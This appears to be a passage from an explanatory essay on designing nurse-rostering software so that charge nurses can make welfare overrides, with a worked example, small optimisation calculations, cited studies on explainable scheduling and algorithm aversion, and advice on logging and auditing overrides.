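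It should also ask people why they do what they do. Under the Church Circles, NS's records would have shown crews from The Hague working the Zoetermeer line day after day. A program trained on those records could have treated them as the right people for it.

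## How should software handle the overrides that remain?

Good software would let staff make an urgent welfare override at once, help them cover the gap it leaves, and keep a short record that the employer can learn from. Building welfare into the objective function reduces the number of overrides but can't remove the need for them, because the data will always lack some relevant facts. Experiments support parts of this design, mainly explaining recommendations and letting staff adjust them, but the other parts are based on reasoning.

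Suppose Ana has worked Monday and Tuesday nights and the program has scheduled her for Wednesday night too. On Wednesday afternoon the charge nurse talks to her, decides she is too tired to work safely, and opens the roster to take her off.

### Reasons for the assignment

The screen should first show why the program gave Ana the shift instead of choosing an alternative the charge nurse is likely to have in mind. It could show that Carla asked for the night off, that moving Ben would leave Thursday's early shift uncovered, and that the program has no penalty for a third night in a row, so it didn't account for the charge nurse's concern. These details would help the charge nurse more than "Covers a staffing gap."

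A study at Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities, suggests that a tool that checks schedules and explains why they fail can help people repair them. In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) asked 28 employees to fix faults in small, invented schedules for field workers. Their tool checks whether each job has exactly one worker with the right skills and equipment, and whether moving one job or swapping two would reduce the largest workload.

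In one question, one worker had three jobs and another had one. If both start and finish at the same depot, the longer round trip is 22.2 units. Giving one of the three jobs to the other worker cuts the longer trip to 19.5 units.

Participants did half the questions by hand and half with the tool. With the tool, they got 74% right instead of 54%, and the median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71. However, the tool's own checks determined which schedules counted as correct. The tool also suggested changes, so the results don't show how much its explanations helped apart from the answers it offered. On one question the tool recommended a schedule that wasn't the best, and every respondent gave an answer that was optimal by the tool's standards. Two of the five authors work for Terranova.

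A hospital study is less encouraging about explanations alone. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers and their assistants, reviewed six suggested roster changes with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Participants mostly liked the explanations but accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without them. Eye tracking showed that they spent about 64% of their viewing time on the roster itself when explanations appeared, compared with about 71% when they didn't.

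Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people instead of helping them check the suggestions. Some of the change was unavoidable because there was more text to read. The study counted how many suggestions people accepted but didn't measure whether they accepted the right ones, and 16 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Still, a hospital should judge explanations by whether they help staff catch more bad shifts, not by whether staff like them or accept more advice.

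Evidence from daily use is harder to interpret. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system in Taiwan that explains its workload predictions. Rollwagen and colleagues report that the evaluation covered 156 nurses, that scheduling took less time and produced fewer errors, and that nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. But the evaluation compared results before and after the whole system was introduced, so the gains may not come from the explanations, and satisfied nurses may be more likely to read them.

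### Locking the change

The charge nurse now takes Ana off the shift and locks the change. If x is 1 when Ana works Wednesday night and 0 when she doesn't, the lock adds the hard constraint x = 0. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (2018), on which the Terranova tool builds, includes constraints of this kind, called "fixed decisions". Without the lock, the next run could put Ana back on the shift, because the program's data about her hasn't changed. The lock should expire after that night, since permanent locks may accumulate until no roster is feasible.

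Forecasting experiments suggest that staff will rely more on a scheduling program if they can change the roster it produces. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 students had ranked on a math test. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

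A second experiment varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who could change nothing, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could move its forecasts by 10 or by 5 percentiles and 68% of those who could move them by only 2. People seem to want some control, but not necessarily much. Participants who could adjust the forecasts often made them worse, but they still did better on average than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model.

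Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found much the same with 280 people who predicted bicycle rentals. About 74% chose to use the model when they could adjust it, compared with 51% when they couldn't. Showing how the model worked made no significant difference to that choice, or to accuracy. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they saw.

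These results don't carry over directly to Ana, because a shift can't be adjusted slightly in the way a forecast can be moved by two percentiles. She either works on Wednesday or doesn't. Participants also had no private information, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not suit people who have some. The nearest equivalent in a roster is a cap on the number of shifts a manager can change. That could work for routine adjustments, but a cap of ten would stop a manager from relieving an eleventh exhausted nurse. An employer could reasonably limit changes to the demand forecast and leave welfare overrides uncapped.

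### Covering the shift

The program should next rebuild the rest of the roster around the lock, changing shifts for as few people as possible. Suppose the ward is meant to have two nurses on Wednesday night, and Dev is the other one. As in the first example, the program adds 30 penalty points for a missing nurse and 10 for a refused request. It also adds 15 for each colleague whose published shifts it changes.

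| Cover for Wednesday night | Penalty Z | Colleagues moved | Z plus 15 for each colleague moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, with Carla taking his Thursday early shift | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Carla, who asked for the night off | 10 | 1 | 25 |
| Nobody, which leaves Dev alone | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The program picks the second row because of the extra penalty. Without it, the program would pick the first row and change two people's plans. If the penalty were more than 20 points, the program would leave Dev to work alone rather than move anyone. A ward that needs two nurses at night to be safe should therefore make that a hard constraint.

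The charge nurse should see all three options, with the names of the people affected and what each would lose. She can then phone Carla before choosing. The case for this step rests on reasoning rather than experiments: an override that spares Ana can pass the bad night to Carla. If charge nurses can change anything freely, they may call the most obliging colleague most often, or mostly spare their friends. A running count of the extra shifts each person has taken on because of overrides would show either pattern.

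Carla should get a reason too. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022) presents a method that searches for the best set of reasons why a schedule didn't meet an employee's preference. In a user study, people appreciated its explanations more than human-written ones. That doesn't show the schedules were fair. Rollwagen and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people think a system was fairer even when it wasn't.

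The display must also show whether the ward stays safely staffed, and a chart may be a poor way to do it. Rollwagen and colleagues showed participants forecasts with a shaded band that was wider when uncertainty was greater. When asked which day was most uncertain, people often picked the day the band reached its highest point instead of the day it was widest. Their confidence in their decisions also fell, from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. A sentence such as "One more absence tonight would leave the ward below its minimum" would be harder to misread. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend linking uncertainty to a concrete action in this way, but they haven't tested it.

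### Recording a reason

Once the change is in force, the program should prompt the charge nurse for a reason. A short list would cover most cases: fatigue, a missed break, unsafe staffing, danger, a patient's need, a wrong forecast, and "other". Rollwagen and colleagues recommend letting planners explain why they accept or reject advice, again without testing the idea.

An employer can use the reasons staff record for overrides to decide what to fix. Suppose charge nurses take someone off a third night 80 times in a year. If they cite fatigue in 60 of those cases, the hospital should probably add a penalty for third nights. If they cite a wrong forecast in 60, a new penalty would not help, and the hospital should look at how it forecasts patient numbers.

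Requiring a reason for each override takes time and may reveal private facts to managers, for example that Ana was up all night with a sick child. A charge nurse who dislikes writing that down may leave Ana on the shift or choose the first reason on the list. The program can reduce the problem by asking about the shift rather than the person and by accepting "prefer not to say". The employer can also keep the log out of appraisals, whatever legal protection staff already have. Making reasons optional would deter fewer people from overriding, but the records would be patchier and might lack the most sensitive cases.

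The log should also store the original assignment, the options on the screen, the option the charge nurse chose, and the time each step took. It should include shifts that nobody changed, so that an auditor can compare them with the overridden ones. A button labeled "I would change this but can't" would record some of the overrides that staff want but are unable to make.

### Reporting back

A week later, the program could show the charge nurse whether the ward was short that night, whether Carla got her rest back, and whether Ana returned for her next shift. One case proves little, so results for a few dozen similar nights would be more useful, especially if they included third nights that went ahead as planned.

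Research on forecasting offers some support for showing both. Experiments in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025) found that feedback could influence whether people preferred human or algorithmic forecasts, and that guidance on the accuracy of both could remove this effect.

### When to ask a person

The charge nurse happened to talk to Ana. Software could prompt such conversations, but a prompt for every shift would soon become one more thing to click away. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which parts of a decision are worth a person's time. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking one question is

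b² × v,

where v is the variance in people's answers that the software's data can't predict, and b is how much a one-unit change in that unpredicted part changes the outcome.

Suppose a hospital gives each night a risk score. One extra point of tiredness, on a ten-point scale, adds 3 to the score, and the unpredicted part of tiredness has a standard deviation of 2 points, so asking about it is worth 3² × 2² = 36. An extra patient adds 4 to the score, but the forecast's error has a standard deviation of only half a patient, so asking about patient numbers is worth 4² × 0.5² = 4. The program should therefore ask how tired Ana is. If the forecast is always two patients too low, the program can add two without asking.

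Tan and colleagues tested the method on reviews of up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human judgments on three of ten aspects, combined with an AI's ratings of all ten, predicted a paper's score almost as well as human judgments on all ten. But a language model extracted the human judgments from existing reviews, so the study didn't involve asking reviewers questions. The method chose the same three aspects for every paper, which suggests a ward might manage with a short, fixed list of questions.

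Recommendations can also take into account what people already know. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online hiring game with 1,083 players, who knew which job each applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type. The algorithm had data only on the type. All the engineering applicants were good, which players could see for themselves. One version of the algorithm recommended the best choice for all applicants of a given type. A "complementary" version ignored the engineers and recommended the best choice for the other applicants of that type.

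| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best choice for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |

The algorithm alone would have got 76% right, so only the complementary version clearly beat it. That version worked because players overruled it where they knew better. If charge nurses reliably notice exhaustion, a roster program could likewise concentrate on what they can't easily see, such as whether moving Carla tonight leaves Friday without a senior nurse. But the players had a chart showing exactly how job and personality type determined who was good, and charge nurses have nothing like it.

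### Overrides that can't wait

Some overrides should take effect before anyone reviews them. Let p be the chance that a reviewer stops a harmful override, L the harm this avoids, d the harm from each hour of delay and t the hours of waiting. Review should come first only if

pL > dt.

Suppose a reviewer would stop one override in 20, avoiding 60 points of harm each time. Review then prevents an average of 3 points of harm per override. If each hour of delay on Wednesday afternoon adds 2 points of harm, because cover gets harder to find, a one-hour wait is acceptable but a four-hour wait isn't. For a shift next month, waiting for review does little harm.

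Nobody will estimate these quantities in the middle of a shift, so the employer should turn them into a rule beforehand. Overrides for danger, exhaustion or unsafe staffing could take effect at once if the shift starts within 24 hours, with a review the next day. Changes to later shifts could wait for approval, with a deadline after which they take effect anyway. Without the deadline, unanswered requests would leave the final decision to the software. In interviews for *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling*, nurses and nurse leaders disagreed about priorities but agreed that human planners must keep final responsibility.

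Letting an override take effect immediately is dangerous when it takes protection away from somebody else, as the dispatcher's cancellation did in the Lucas Pollard case. Requiring approval first could have delayed other calls, but automatically alerting the senior clinician would not have. The roster program can similarly separate Ana's removal from Carla's extra night. Ana's removal takes effect immediately, while the extra night needs Carla's agreement and a check that she will have enough rest. If she declines or the check fails, the program should alert a senior manager that the night is still short-staffed.

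### How to audit overrides

An audit should start from every shift rostered as a nurse's third consecutive night, whether or not anyone changed it. For each one, the hospital would record costs, such as agency pay and the charge nurse's time, and welfare, such as missed breaks, injuries, sick leave the following week and late patient checks. It would measure these for the replacement as well as for the nurse who went home, because otherwise moving a bad night from Ana to Carla would count as an improvement.

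Auditors then need to compare similar cases. Matching nights by ward, season, staffing and number of patients would help, but the roster doesn't record tiredness. The hospital could ask everyone due to work a third night to rate their fatigue beforehand, and hide individual answers from managers so that people answer honestly. Auditors could then compare nurses who worked the third night with equally tired nurses who didn't.

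Where it is ethical, the hospital can randomly assign wards to different versions of the interface. Staff could be required to give a reason for each override on some wards but not on others. Some wards could see explanations beside each shift, and others only after a click. As in the trial of roster changes suggested earlier, every ward would keep its emergency overrides, and the auditors would compare all the shifts in each group.

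Such a trial needs enough shifts. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two percentages at the usual threshold, each group needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) / δ²

shifts, where p is the average of the two percentages and δ is the difference between them. To detect a fall in missed breaks from 30% to 25% of shifts, each group needs about 1,300 shifts. A fall in injuries from 2% to 1.5% would take about 11,000. Shifts on the same ward resemble one another, so the true numbers are higher. One hospital could probably study missed breaks by itself but would have to pool its injury data with others.

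Staff will also want to know what the employer may do with the results. One participant in Rollwagen and colleagues' study worried that a personnel department could use optimized schedules to justify cutting jobs. A hospital could use audit data the same way, for instance if they showed that wards usually coped when a charge nurse sent someone home. The hospital should agree on permitted uses with staff before it collects any records, because charge nurses who expect their overrides to lead to the ward losing a post will stop making or recording them.
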